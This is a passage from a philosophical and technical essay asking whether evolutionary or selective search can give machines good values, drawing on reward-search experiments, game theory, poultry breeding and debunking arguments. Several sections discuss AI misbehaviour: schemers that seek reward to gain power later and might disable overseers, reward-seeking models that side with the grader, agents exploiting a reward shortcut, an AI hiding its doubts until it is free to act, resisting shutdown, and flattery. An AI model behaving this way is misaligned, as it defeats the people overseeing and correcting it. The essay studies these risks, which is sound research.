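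With an uneven electorate, the voting rule matters too. Suppose two voters have the function 100 and three have 011. If we count approvals, B and C beat A by three to two. If each voter instead splits one vote equally among the outcomes it approves, A wins with 2 votes to 1.5 each for B and C. A designer could defend either rule as fair, but that would be a value judgement about procedures. It is also unclear why fairness to randomly generated functions should matter. In an ordinary election, each vote counts equally because the voters are people with interests of their own.

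### Functions that endorse themselves

A designer might instead test each function by its own standard. The designer gives a machine the function U, asks whether it would rather keep U or have some other function V, and retains U if the machine would keep it. This seems to leave the judgement entirely to the machine that has U.

The trouble is that the machine uses U to answer the question. Let *o*(U) be the outcome that a machine with U brings about, and *o*(V) the outcome that a machine with V brings about in the same situation. A machine with U brings about whichever available outcome U rates highest, so

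U(*o*(U)) ≥ U(*o*(V))

for every V. By its own standard, the machine never gains by switching. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goal-directed systems would try to protect their utility functions for this reason.

If a tie is enough to pass, all eight functions pass. A stricter test requires that keeping U is sometimes better, and never worse, by U's own ratings than switching to any other function. Suppose that any two of the outcomes, or all three, may be available, and that a machine picks at random among outcomes it rates equally. When only A and C are available, a machine with 100 always brings about A, while a machine with 101 does so half the time, so keeping 100 is better by 100's ratings. When only B and C are available, a machine with 101 always brings about C, while a machine with 100 may bring about either, so keeping 101 is better by 101's ratings.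 Checking the other pairs in the same way shows that six functions pass and only 000 and 111 fail, because they rate all outcomes equally.

The strict test provides only about 0.4 bits of selection. With fifty outcomes, it would still remove just two functions. Opposite functions such as 100 and 011 both pass, so almost everything about the machine's values would depend on the generator.

There are exceptions. A function could give a high score to its own replacement. A machine might also accept a new function in exchange for enough of what it currently values. And the inequality assumes that the machine is good at getting what scores highest under U, which isn't true of every learner. In Singh and colleagues' grid world, for instance, an agent can score higher on the fitness function if its reward function also punishes thirst. But none of these makes the test favour good functions over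 bad ones.

### A criterion for choosing the criterion

If the candidates can't supply a criterion, a designer could appeal to a higher criterion, but that one would need justifying too. A designer who keeps functions that approve A might say that most people would accept this criterion. Someone can then ask why most people's acceptance should decide the matter, and any answer will appeal to a further criterion, which raises the same question.

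Choosing the criterion at random doesn't usefully end this regress. Suppose we randomly draw one of six criteria: approve A, approve B, approve C, reject A, reject B or reject C. Each of the eight functions meets exactly three of them, so each has the same one-in-two chance of being kept, as in a lottery.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) describes a similar regress in statistics. An analyst has to choose which variables and categories to consider, and any procedure for checking that choice must itself specify what to check. Fauriat calls this a meta-level no-free-lunch, though it neither follows from Wolpert and Macready's theorems nor depends on them. Fauriat still holds that some ways of setting up a problem are demonstrably better than others, but that no formal procedure makes the choice for us.

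One of the three standard philosophical responses to a regress of this kind is to stop somewhere. A designer could say that suffering is bad and that this needs no further support. Many people would find that a reasonable place to stop, but it is openly a value judgement. A more technical-sounding stopping point, such as survival or novelty, is no better supported, and it is harder to see why anyone should care about it.

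Another response is to accept circular justification, in which criteria support each other or themselves. But opposite criteria can both be justified this way. "Approve A" ranks highest if we judge criteria by whether they keep functions that approve A, and the same is true of "reject A" by its own standard. A more plausible version starts with a person's judgements about many particular cases and general principles, and adjusts them to fit each other. This can expose mistakes that a tiny circle would hide, but the starting judgements come from the person.

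The remaining response is to deny that values need a foundation. People already have values when they begin to reflect, and they can revise any of them for a specific reason without first justifying all of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, combines this view with an acceptance of circular justification. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), he argues that we can examine our ways of thinking only with the minds we have, and that we should do so as well as we can instead of trying to start from nothing. *Created Already in Motion* (2008) adds that no argument can persuade a rock, or a mind that has no tendency to be moved by arguments.

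Yudkowsky recognizes that other minds could reason in a similar circle and reach opposite conclusions. In his 2008 essay on justification, he imagines creatures who expect whatever has happened often to stop happening. When asked why they keep using a method that has always failed, they answer that it has never worked before. We can't refute them by their own standards, but Yudkowsky doesn't think this is a reason to abandon ours.

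I find this the most convincing of the three responses, but it is little help to a designer who wants to avoid using their own values. A machine that already has the function 100 could reason the same way, starting from 100. But the people deciding whether to build it with 100 or 011 start from what they already care about.

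## What evolutionary search over rewards and preferences has produced

Functions that pass a designer's criterion may contain values the designer never thought about. Researchers have searched for reward functions by computer, proved which preferences selection favours in simple games, and bred animals under different selection rules. Their results give some idea of how closely the survivors match the selection criterion.

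### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Singh and colleagues define the best reward function as the one whose agents reach the highest expected fitness, and they use this definition in a grid world with food and water. One candidate rewards agents for fitness as they gain it, but others can lead to higher expected fitness, even in simple worlds.

A small example shows why. Suppose an agent must press the correct button out of ten, then the correct button out of another ten, and its fitness rises only if both are correct. It guesses at random until it gets a reward, then repeats whatever was rewarded. If its reward is fitness, each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, so about 40% of agents succeed within 50 attempts. If the reward function also rewards pressing the correct first button, an agent can learn one button at a time, and about 97% succeed within 50 attempts.

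The fitness function gives no credit for pressing the first button alone, but an agent with the better reward function will value pressing it. This helps only because the agent's life is short. Over a million attempts, an agent that learned from fitness alone would lose only about the first hundred, and the two reward functions would be almost equally good. The best reward function depends on the learner and its circumstances as well as on the fitness function.

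Evolving what an agent finds rewarding predates this framework. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited two neural networks. One evaluated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life, while the other chose its actions and learned from changes in the evaluation. The creatures ate, reproduced and died without a fitness function scoring them. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) uses a similar arrangement. Its agents inherit a mutated copy of their parent's reward function, learn to maximize it, and die of hunger or old age.

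### Metoyer's search for drives

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, asked whether reward functions found by search help an agent learn, whether they also help on a new task, and whether they resist an exploit that was absent during the search.

The agents moved around small grid worlds containing keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward function gave an agent four needs, which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or "toggling", which meant opening or closing a door or opening a box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief per event, and a rate at which it grew back, so each candidate was a list of twelve numbers.

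If *h*ₖ is the current level of need *k*, between 0 and 1, and *w*ₖ is its weight, the agent's total drive is

V = Σ *w*ₖ · *h*ₖ², summed over the four needs.

The reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. Every need starts at 0.5. In one of the reward functions that Metoyer eventually selected, dropping has a weight of 0.966, and a single drop reduces that need to zero. The first drop therefore gives a reward of 0.966 × 0.5² ≈ 0.24, and later drops give none because the need never rises again.

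Agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn from the sum of this reward and the task's own reward. A candidate's fitness was its agents' success rate, averaged over all of training and across two tasks. In one, the agent had to use a key to get through a locked door, and in the other it had to unlock a door and pick up a box.

Metoyer compared two search methods, each with 120 candidates. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly shifts and reshapes it toward those that scored well. The other method drew all 120 at random. The search took 1,440 training runs, and another 120 runs retested the top three candidates from each method. The best evolutionary candidate scored 0.707 in the search, and the best random one scored 0.610. On retesting, all three evolutionary finalists scored lower and all three random finalists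 scored higher, leaving the evolutionary winner at 0.596 and the random winner at 0.632.

Metoyer suggests that random search did so well because only a few features mattered. The better candidates tended to reward pickups and toggles, and not to let those two needs grow back. A random candidate has each of these four features half the time, so about 1 in 16 should have all four, or seven or eight out of 120. Finding one with all four takes four bits of selection, in the terms used earlier, and picking the best of 120 provides about five and a half.

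Metoyer then trained new agents with both winners and compared them with three other arrangements, on the two search tasks and a third task the search had never used. The third task has several doors, and the agent must find a key in a side room before it can open the locked one. The table gives average success rates over training.

| Reward added to the task's own | Key and door | Unlock and pick up | Unseen task |
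| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary winner | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Random-search winner | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

So the selected drives were useful beyond the tasks used to select them. The hand-designed reward did even better on the unseen task, but Metoyer had specified in it which key and door counted for that task. One unseen task is also weak evidence about transfer in general.

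Both searches used the same criterion, but it did not determine whether the winner rewarded dropping things. The evolutionary winner puts its largest weight on dropping, while the random-search winner slightly penalizes it, by at most 0.003 per drop. Metoyer found no significant difference between the two winners on either search task. It is also unclear whether rewarding drops helps. Among the randomly drawn candidates, those with a positive weight on dropping had lower average fitness (0.105) than those with a negative weight (0.171), but the order reversed when Metoyer included the evolutionary candidates.

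### A shortcut that was absent from the search

Metoyer then retrained agents on the key-and-door task using the drives that had won the evolutionary search. For half of the agents, a previously useless action now reset all four needs to zero without penalty. Average success was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. All 20 agents without the reset learned to solve the task reliably, but only four of the 20 with it did. Agents trained on the task's own reward alone had averaged 0.286, so when the reset was available, agents did worse with the selected drives than without any.

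The reward function explains why the reset was attractive. At the start of an episode, emptying the needs for views, pickups, drops and toggles gives rewards of about 0.14, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.10. The total, 0.64, is the most these drives can provide in a whole episode, and one press on the first step collects all of it. Metoyer had calculated this figure beforehand and used it to predict the collapse.

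An agent could have earned both rewards by pressing the reset once and then solving the task, but most never learned to do so. They collected an average of 0.637 per episode from the drives, and their behaviour stayed fairly random to the end. They didn't overuse the reset, pressing it on 7.9% of steps in the last tenth of training, compared with the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. A likely explanation for their failure is that the drives had helped by rewarding agents for handling keys and doors, and the reset gave just as much reward without any of that.

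The search could not have favoured candidates that resist the reset, because no candidate encountered a reset. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits and more varied tasks in the search, which would help with the exploits someone has thought of.

### What the experimenter decided

Metoyer didn't choose the twelve numbers in either winner. But a good deal else had to be in place before a computer could choose them:

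| Part of the procedure | Metoyer's choice |
| --- | --- |
| What a reward can respond to | Four kinds of event, with rules for borderline cases (closing a door counts as a toggle, for example) |
| Form of the reward | The fall in a weighted sum of squared needs, all starting at 0.5 |
| Range of candidates | Weights from −1 to 1 and reliefs from 0 to 1, with an even chance in random draws that a need never grows back |
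| Use in training | Added at full strength to the task's own reward |
| Learner | PPO with one group of settings and about two million steps per run |
| Tasks | Two for the search and one for the transfer test, after discarding four as too easy or too hard |
| Fitness | Success averaged over training, both tasks counting equally |
| Size of the search | 120 candidates per method, three runs per task |
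| Final pick | The best of three finalists after ten new runs per task |
| The reset | Absent from the search, added afterwards |

The first three rows describe the generator, which excludes many values in advance. For example, no candidate could reward an agent for carrying the key towards the door, because no event corresponds to that. The rows on fitness and the final pick contain the criterion, and the learner and tasks determine which candidates meet it.

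Few of these choices express a judgement about what the agents should value. Metoyer presumably used four generic events because they were easy to detect and not tied to one task. The fitness function counts solved tasks, but Metoyer need not have cared whether a simulated agent gets through a door. Leaving out the reset was also deliberate, since that omission was the point of the test. In most projects, nobody decides which exploits to leave out, and the search cannot detect those either.

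### Preferences that survive in games

Related work in economics uses proofs rather than experiments. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences will prevail if people act rationally on their preferences, but the preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. Nobody in their model can see anyone else's preferences.

One might expect selfishness to win, because the criterion is a person's own payoff. Alger and Weibull show that a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality is evolutionarily stable instead. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the payoff from doing *x* when the other person does *y*. Someone with these preferences chooses *x* to maximize

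(1 − κ) · π(*x*, *y*) + κ · π(*x*, *x*).

The first part is the person's actual payoff. The second is the payoff they would get if the other person did the same, and κ is the weight on it. When κ is 0, only the actual payoff counts, and when κ is 1, the person does whatever would bring the best payoff if everyone did it.

In the theorem, the stable value of κ equals the *assortativity* of matching, σ, which measures how much more likely people are to meet their own type than by chance. The value of σ is 0 when pairs form at random, which makes selfishness stable, and 1 when people always meet their own type.

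Suppose two people can each give up 1 unit of payoff so that the other gains 3. If *x* is one person's choice and *y* is the other's, with 1 for giving and 0 for not giving, then π(*x*, *y*) = 3*y* − *x*, and π(*x*, *x*) = 2*x*. Giving changes the first part of the formula by −(1 − κ) and the second by 2κ, for a total of 3κ − 1. A person therefore gives if κ is above 1/3.

We can check that selection leads to the same threshold. Suppose that a share *p* of the population gives, and that each person meets their own type with probability σ and otherwise meets someone at random. A giver then meets another giver with probability σ + (1 − σ)*p*, and a non-giver meets one with probability (1 − σ)*p*. The difference is σ, so givers receive 3σ more on average and give up 1, which leaves them better off when σ is above 1/3.

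| Assortativity σ | Stable weight κ | Payoff of giving minus payoff of not giving | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | nobody gives |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | nobody gives |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | everybody gives |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | everybody gives |

In every row, the selection criterion is a person's own material payoff. The preferences that survive still range from pure selfishness to pure "what if everyone did this" reasoning, and the difference comes entirely from who meets whom.

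Somebody has to decide how agents are matched in a computer simulation, whereas in nature usually nobody does. If a programmer evolves agents in this game and pairs them at random, the agents will become selfish. If the programmer instead pairs each agent with a copy of itself half the time, perhaps because that needs less memory, the agents will evolve to give. The choice of matching therefore determines the agents' morality, even if the programmer wasn't thinking about morality. The programmer also sets the payoffs. With a cost of 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 2/3, and agents with κ = 0.5 stop giving.

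### One criterion, two kinds of hen

Poultry breeders ran into a similar problem. Egg producers often keep several hens in one cage, where the birds may peck each other to death. If a breeder picks the hens that lay the most eggs, some of those hens may lay well partly because they bully their cage-mates.

Suppose a cage holds nine hens and a gentle hen lays five eggs a week. A bully lays one more, but reduces the laying of each of the other eight by half an egg. In any mixed cage, each bully lays 1.5 more eggs than each gentle hen, so breeding from the best individual layers spreads bullying. This can reduce the total number of eggs, because nine gentle hens lay 45 a week and nine bullies lay only 18.

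In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir housed hens with their relatives and kept or rejected each family based on how the group performed, rather than selecting individual hens. Within a few generations, yearly mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% to about 9%, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. A commercial strain bred for individual output had far more deaths under similar conditions.

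Both kinds of breeder could describe their criterion as "more eggs", but they got different birds because one counted each hen's eggs and the other counted the whole cage's. Housing relatives together also grouped similar hens, so a gentle hen mostly spared others that tended to be gentle.

Muir wanted more eggs and fewer dead hens, and got both. But in crowded cages, a breeder with the same goal who selected individual hens might well have produced aggressive birds that no breeder wanted. The traits of the selected birds can therefore be a poor guide to what the breeder valued.

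### When selection reproduces the judges' views

Selection sometimes reproduces the judgements behind it. *Alignment by Socialization* models an agent that repeatedly has to weigh its task against other considerations, with users' rewards determining which copies of the agent continue. An agent that learns separately for each type of situation ends up putting the task first exactly as often as the rewards there favour doing so. If 70% of the rewards favour the task, it puts the task first 70% of the time.

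This is a close match, but it depends on experience. In a simulation, this agent took about 1,260 generations, or roughly nine encounters with each situation, to do better than one that applied a single fixed formula everywhere. Where people disagree, the agent reproduces the proportions of their disagreement without settling who is right.

### The same behaviour from different motives

All these methods select candidates for their behaviour. As in inverse reinforcement learning, different values can produce the same behaviour, at least during selection.

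The eight functions over A, B and C give a small example of this. Suppose that only A and B are available during a search, and that the retention rule keeps machines that bring about A. Machines with the functions 100 and 101 always choose A over B, so both survive. If the machines later have to choose between B and C, a machine with 101 always brings about C, while a machine with 100 is indifferent between the two.

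Something similar can happen in real training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this kind of problem systematically, using more than 100 training sequences and more than 250 environments unlike those used in training. It found that salient features strongly influenced which goals the agents pursued in the unfamiliar environments.

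The *behavioral selection model*, introduced in December 2025, applies this reasoning to advanced AI systems. It treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, which are parts of a system's processing that influence its actions, such as goals or habits. A pattern is more likely to influence the finished system if the actions it causes in training lead to its being kept. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motive that would do well by this test:

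- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something closely connected with being selected, for its own sake.
- A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and seeks reward in training because it expects to gain power later.
- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower aims that happened to pay off in training, such as flattering users or writing code that passes particular tests.

If all three were perfectly adapted to training, they would behave identically during it but could differ greatly afterwards. For instance, a schemer might disable its overseers, while a kludge tuned to familiar tasks would be unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting reward is only one of a family of similar motives, and that the assumptions that make it plausible also make the others plausible.

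As its author acknowledges, the model leaves out what a system might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, which could matter more than selection. It also omits cultural change among AI systems once they are in use. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection among our ancestors, and the same could become true of machines.

### Measuring which traits spread

If motives can't be read off behaviour in training, one can still ask which of them training makes more common. Price's equation, which appeared earlier in the discussion of selection, gives a way to calculate this. Let *s* measure how strongly an answer from a language model shows some trait, and let *w* be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that answer, so that *w* averages 1. The average level of the trait changes by

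Δ*s̄* = Cov(*w*, *s*) + E[*w* · Δ*s*].

The second term, called transmission, matters here if the same answer's score can change, as it can when *s* depends on the network's internal activity.

For example, suppose that a model thinks about how it will be graded in 20% of its answers, and that these answers are correct 80% of the time and its other answers 50% of the time. Each training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer, relative to wrong ones, by 1.2. After one step, the share of answers that involve thinking about the grader rises to about 20.9%, although nobody rewarded the model for thinking about it. If both kinds of answer had been correct equally often, the covariance between thinking about the grader and being correct would have been zero, and the share would have stayed at 20%. In that case selection doesn't affect the motive, and its frequency depends on the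 model that training started from.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation on a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. It uses features found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate components. The experiment held the scores of existing answers fixed, which makes the second term zero and so isolates selection. Over 20 training steps, the equation accurately accounted for the changes in the features. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved, but less with how far it moved or the path it took. The features levelled off early, while the model kept getting more answers right.

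A larger project along these lines is *Trait Selection Decomposition*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a formal framework that expresses the pressures on a trait as measurable quantities, so that people can test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about misaligned traits. The team checked it on several training procedures and models. One prediction is that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as wanting reward.

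A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests why variety might have this effect. An agent can solve each task either with a method specific to that task or by working out what the grader rewards. Both can eventually succeed, and each improves with practice. If practice at reasoning about the grader carries over to other tasks at a tenth of its strength, training on eleven tasks improves this skill twice as fast as training on one. Methods that carry over less gain less from variety. With enough different tasks, reasoning about the grader can become the main approach even if it was very rare at first. The model unrealistically assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other. *Physics of RL* suggests testing the model on small language models before trusting its details.

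Starting conditions matter in these models too. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which strategies that are already common get more practice and so become more common. When several ways of thinking would succeed under the reward, what an agent learned before training with rewards can determine which one it adopts, so the generator can influence motives too.

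Evidence from large models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that had no safety training. They used made-up documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which side it took. Later versions sided with the grader more often. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, including how much training they had, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

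The test separates motives that ordinary training doesn't. A designer hoping to obtain machine values by selection could therefore add it to the retention rule and discard every version that sides with the grader. That would remove some unwanted motives, but the designer would first have to decide whom the machine should side with instead.

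## Whether evolved values would be good ones

If a search does produce a machine with definite values that nobody picked, the people who live with it will still want to know whether those values are good. The usual reason for optimism is that natural selection had no aim, yet it produced creatures that love their children and sometimes help strangers. A similar process in a computer might therefore produce machines that care about others.

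### Bostrom's two objections

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, accepts that evolution led to human values once, but gives two reasons not to rely on it for machines.

A powerful search may find something that meets the formal criterion but is not what the designers intended. A designer who wants kind machines might score them by how rarely the simulated people around them complain. The search could then favour machines that punish anyone who complains. The designer could prevent this with a criterion that captured everything they wanted, but writing one would mean solving the problem that evolution was supposed to solve.

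This objection usually applies even to people who want values that nobody chose, because they still have hopes that the search could fail to meet. Gudmunsen, for example, wants evolved agents to offer a moral view from outside humanity, and would presumably be disappointed by agents that cared only about stacking blocks.

Bostrom's second objection is that the process itself could be terrible. Natural selection works largely through hunger, disease and predation, and a simulation detailed enough to evolve minds like ours might contain creatures that suffer as animals do. This isn't a serious worry for a list of twelve numbers in a grid world. But the more closely a simulation resembles natural history, the more reason we have to expect both human-like values and suffering from it.

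### Running evolution twice

The argument from human evolution also relies on a single case. It shows that evolution can lead to human values, but not that it would do so again, even under similar pressures.

Suppose a world contains fifty possible outcomes, and survival depends on a creature's attitude to only ten of them. Selection settles those ten attitudes. The other forty don't affect survival, so 2^40 functions, about a trillion, are equally fit. If chance settles those forty, two runs of the same world will on average disagree about twenty of them. A powerful machine from the second run could therefore create a world that the survivors of the first run would find nearly worthless.

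The differences might also grow. Creatures change their surroundings, as humans did by farming and building cities, and the new surroundings change what selection favours next. Even if a second run did produce love and loyalty, machines that evolved among other machines might feel them mostly for each other, just as humans, who evolved among humans, mostly care about humans.

Some alignment researchers reply that nobody needs to repeat the selection. Natural selection shaped the brain's reward system, and each person then acquired values by learning from those rewards. An engineer who understood this learning could copy it without the competition between populations. On this view, human values are like a bargain among many fairly simple dispositions, so a small error need not ruin them. For example, someone who grew up finding spiders rewarding and kittens unpleasant would have odd tastes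 but could probably still get along with other people.

Under this reply, the outcome depends less on chance, provided that the theory of how people acquire values is correct. But the reply abandons the original proposal, because an engineer who copies the human mechanism does so out of a desire for the values it tends to produce.

### Selfish machines and domesticated ones

Even if chance settles many of the details, selection might still push values in a predictable direction. In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection will favour selfish machines, even without a deliberate evolutionary search. As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine*, his argument starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. AI systems seem to meet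 all three, since companies use many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems, where "selfish" describes behaviour and doesn't imply conscious intention. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, while a rival's system only avoids getting caught. The rival's system has more options, and if it earns more money, other companies will imitate it. A system that is hard to switch off will also tend to stay in use. Altruism can evolve too, for instance between relatives or between partners who need each other's help, but Hendrycks doubts that these conditions will hold between people and much more capable machines.

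Boudry and Friederich reply that the same three conditions apply to dog breeding, which has made many dogs meek and obedient. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The most important respect here is how much intelligent agents direct the process. Biologists usually call a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that standard AI systems are domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build and release. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets a broad definition of natural selection, but Boudry and Friederich argue that the prediction of selfishness depends on a narrower kind of selection that nobody guides.

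Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated machines would be safe. Breeders have produced vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that machines would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

This disagreement is partly about quantities. Suppose companies make 10% more copies of selfish systems than of other systems in each round. Selfish systems that start as one in a thousand will make up half of the population after about 73 rounds. If inspectors find and delete 15% of the selfish systems in every round, those systems decline instead, because 1.1 × 0.85 is 0.935. But a selfish variant that inspectors catch half as often grows by a factor of 1.1 × 0.925 ≈ 1.02 per round, so it would go from one in a thousand to half of the population in about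 400 rounds.

The last case bears on Boudry and Friederich's argument about deception. They point out that a machine that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't easily explain where the selfishness came from. But random variation could produce a variant that is harder to catch, even if it doesn't deliberately hide anything. Their stronger point is that concealed selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and responding, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

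### Acquired preferences and inherent values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further, arguing that current AI systems have no inherent values for selection to corrupt. According to Heylighen, values began with organisms that must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive. Conditions are good or bad for such an organism depending on whether they help or threaten this rebuilding. Evolution then added internal mechanisms that anticipate natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls such mechanisms *vicarious selectors* and sees human values as a huge hierarchy of them.

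A language model doesn't maintain itself in this way. If the power fails, it stops, and technicians have to restore it. Its goals come from users, and it learned its preferences from human text and feedback. Heylighen therefore says it has acquired preferences rather than inherent values. Developers and users select it for usefulness, which favours submission over dominance. For Heylighen, the danger is flattery, as when a chatbot encourages someone's delusions.

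The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle how a machine will behave. Acquired preferences are enough for values in the thin sense, since a machine can act on a preference wherever it came from. A machine might also resist being switched off because it couldn't finish its task otherwise. Boudry and Friederich set this possibility aside as a separate argument. Heylighen rejects it, arguing that no computer could evaluate every relevant consequence in an open-ended world, so no realistic machine could maximize a utility function there. But a machine doesn't have to evaluate every consequence to predict that being turned off would stop it from completing its task.

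Even if Heylighen's account is entirely correct, it counts against the proposal to evolve machine values. It suggests that today's systems are harmless because they didn't evolve by surviving. A designer who wants values that don't depend on users at all would have to remove the selection for usefulness and let machines compete to persist, as the programs in Tierra did. Heylighen thinks natural selection promotes selfishness at the most basic level, so he and Hendrycks would expect it to do much the same among these machines. The outcome isn't certain, because selection can also favour a kind of morality when similar agents tend to meet, but someone would have to arrange for them to do so.

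The economist Robin Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that, in the very long run, our descendants will mainly value reproduction unless someone stops evolution. Stopping it would require a strong government over the whole of civilization and might lead to slow decay, so Hanson doesn't think it is worth doing. Someone who cares about music for its own sake could accept his forecast and still want to stop evolution despite these drawbacks.

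### Grounding ethics in evolution

Whether to accept that tradeoff depends on what is good, and some writers hope evolution can help answer that question too. *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, an essay on AI alignment, looks for the origin of "ought" in biology. Chemistry contains no goals and human psychology is full of them, so goals must have appeared somewhere in between. Evolution explains how they appeared, because organisms that behaved as if they were seeking food or keeping their temperature steady left more descendants than those that didn't.

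*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* applies a similar idea to machines. An AI that is supposed to learn human values needs a definition of them, and evolved human nature could supply one. The best-known alternative is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. A comment on the proposal argues that human values are not a philosophical mystery and that psychologists can study them with ordinary methods and look for their genetic basis. Perhaps one day they could also run experiments on the evolution of these values in a large enough simulation, if that is morally acceptable.

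The traditional objection is Hume's point that an "ought" doesn't follow from facts alone. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers then mate again sooner. Evolution explains why lions do this without giving us a reason to approve of it.

According to the essay, biology shows how "ought" arose from "is". This explains why some creatures pursue things. But a lion's goals give others, such as the zebra it hunts, no reason to want them fulfilled, just as a tapeworm's hooks give others no reason to want them to work.

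People who want to base value learning on evolutionary psychology don't need to derive an "ought" from evolution if they start with the premise that machines should serve human beings. Facts about human nature then matter in the same way as facts about the body matter to someone who wants to cure a disease. The premise is a value judgement, though a popular one, and it needs refining. Revenge, ambition and hostility to outsiders are probably part of evolved human nature too, and one person's evolved desires often conflict with another's, so someone has to decide which desires a machine should serve.

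### Debunking arguments

Other philosophers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. Their *evolutionary debunking arguments* use the origin of our values to cast doubt on them. Dale and Saad give an example, inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the person has lost their reason for holding it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

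In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection is like the pill. It strongly influenced what people value, but it favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped. If those truths are independent of what anyone thinks, our values would match them only by an extraordinary coincidence.

How extraordinary the coincidence would be depends on what we assume. If every possible moral truth is equally likely, a process that ignores moral truth does no better than a random draw, and with fifty outcomes it would almost certainly miss the truth. But a critic can ask what justifies the equal weights. The philosopher David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Since selection made us value things that promote survival, our values would then be partly right without any coincidence. This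 works only if survival is good, and Street's argument puts that sort of judgement in doubt.

Street gives up the assumption that moral truths are independent of us, but she doesn't conclude that nothing matters. She defends *constructivism*, the view that moral truths are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's own moral attitudes. On this view, different things would have been right if humans had evolved differently. A constructivist could likewise say that the values of evolved machines might be correct for those machines. That would give humans no reason to build them, because what is right for us would still depend on our attitudes.

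Many debunking arguments target only some of our values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's welfare. François Jaquet argues that it undermines our preference for our own species. People can use the values that such arguments don't undermine to correct the rest.

Dale and Saad ask what these arguments mean for someone who has to give an AI its values. If an engineer became convinced that evolution had discredited every human value, it wouldn't help to tell the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because choosing that instruction also rests on a value judgement. Arguments that discredit only some values are easier to handle, since the engineer can remove those values. Even a bad argument could cause trouble if it convinced an AI. An AI that first encountered debunking arguments after its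 release might change values that its developers had already tested. One that encountered them in training might hide its doubts until it was free to act on them, as a child in a strict religious family might.

Debunking arguments count as much against newly evolved values as against the ones we have, so they don't favour evolving new ones. If human values are suspect because selection ignored moral truth, then so are values that survive an artificial search that ignores it. A designer could avoid this by selecting for moral truth, but that would require the moral knowledge that the argument says we lack.

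Comparing the two sets of values wouldn't solve the problem either. If humans and evolved machines both cared about fairness, this could mean only that both had faced similar pressures to cooperate. Disagreement might be more useful because it could draw attention to a human attitude that nobody had thought to question, as Gudmunsen hopes. People would still have to decide for themselves whether the attitude was a mistake.

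### Judging values by values

The argument that evolution might produce good values again because it did so once depends on the premise that human values are good. Humans judge that premise using values that came from the same evolutionary history. If lions could assess their own evolution, they might be just as pleased with the result. We need a standard to call an evolved value good or bad, and evolution has influenced every standard that humans have.

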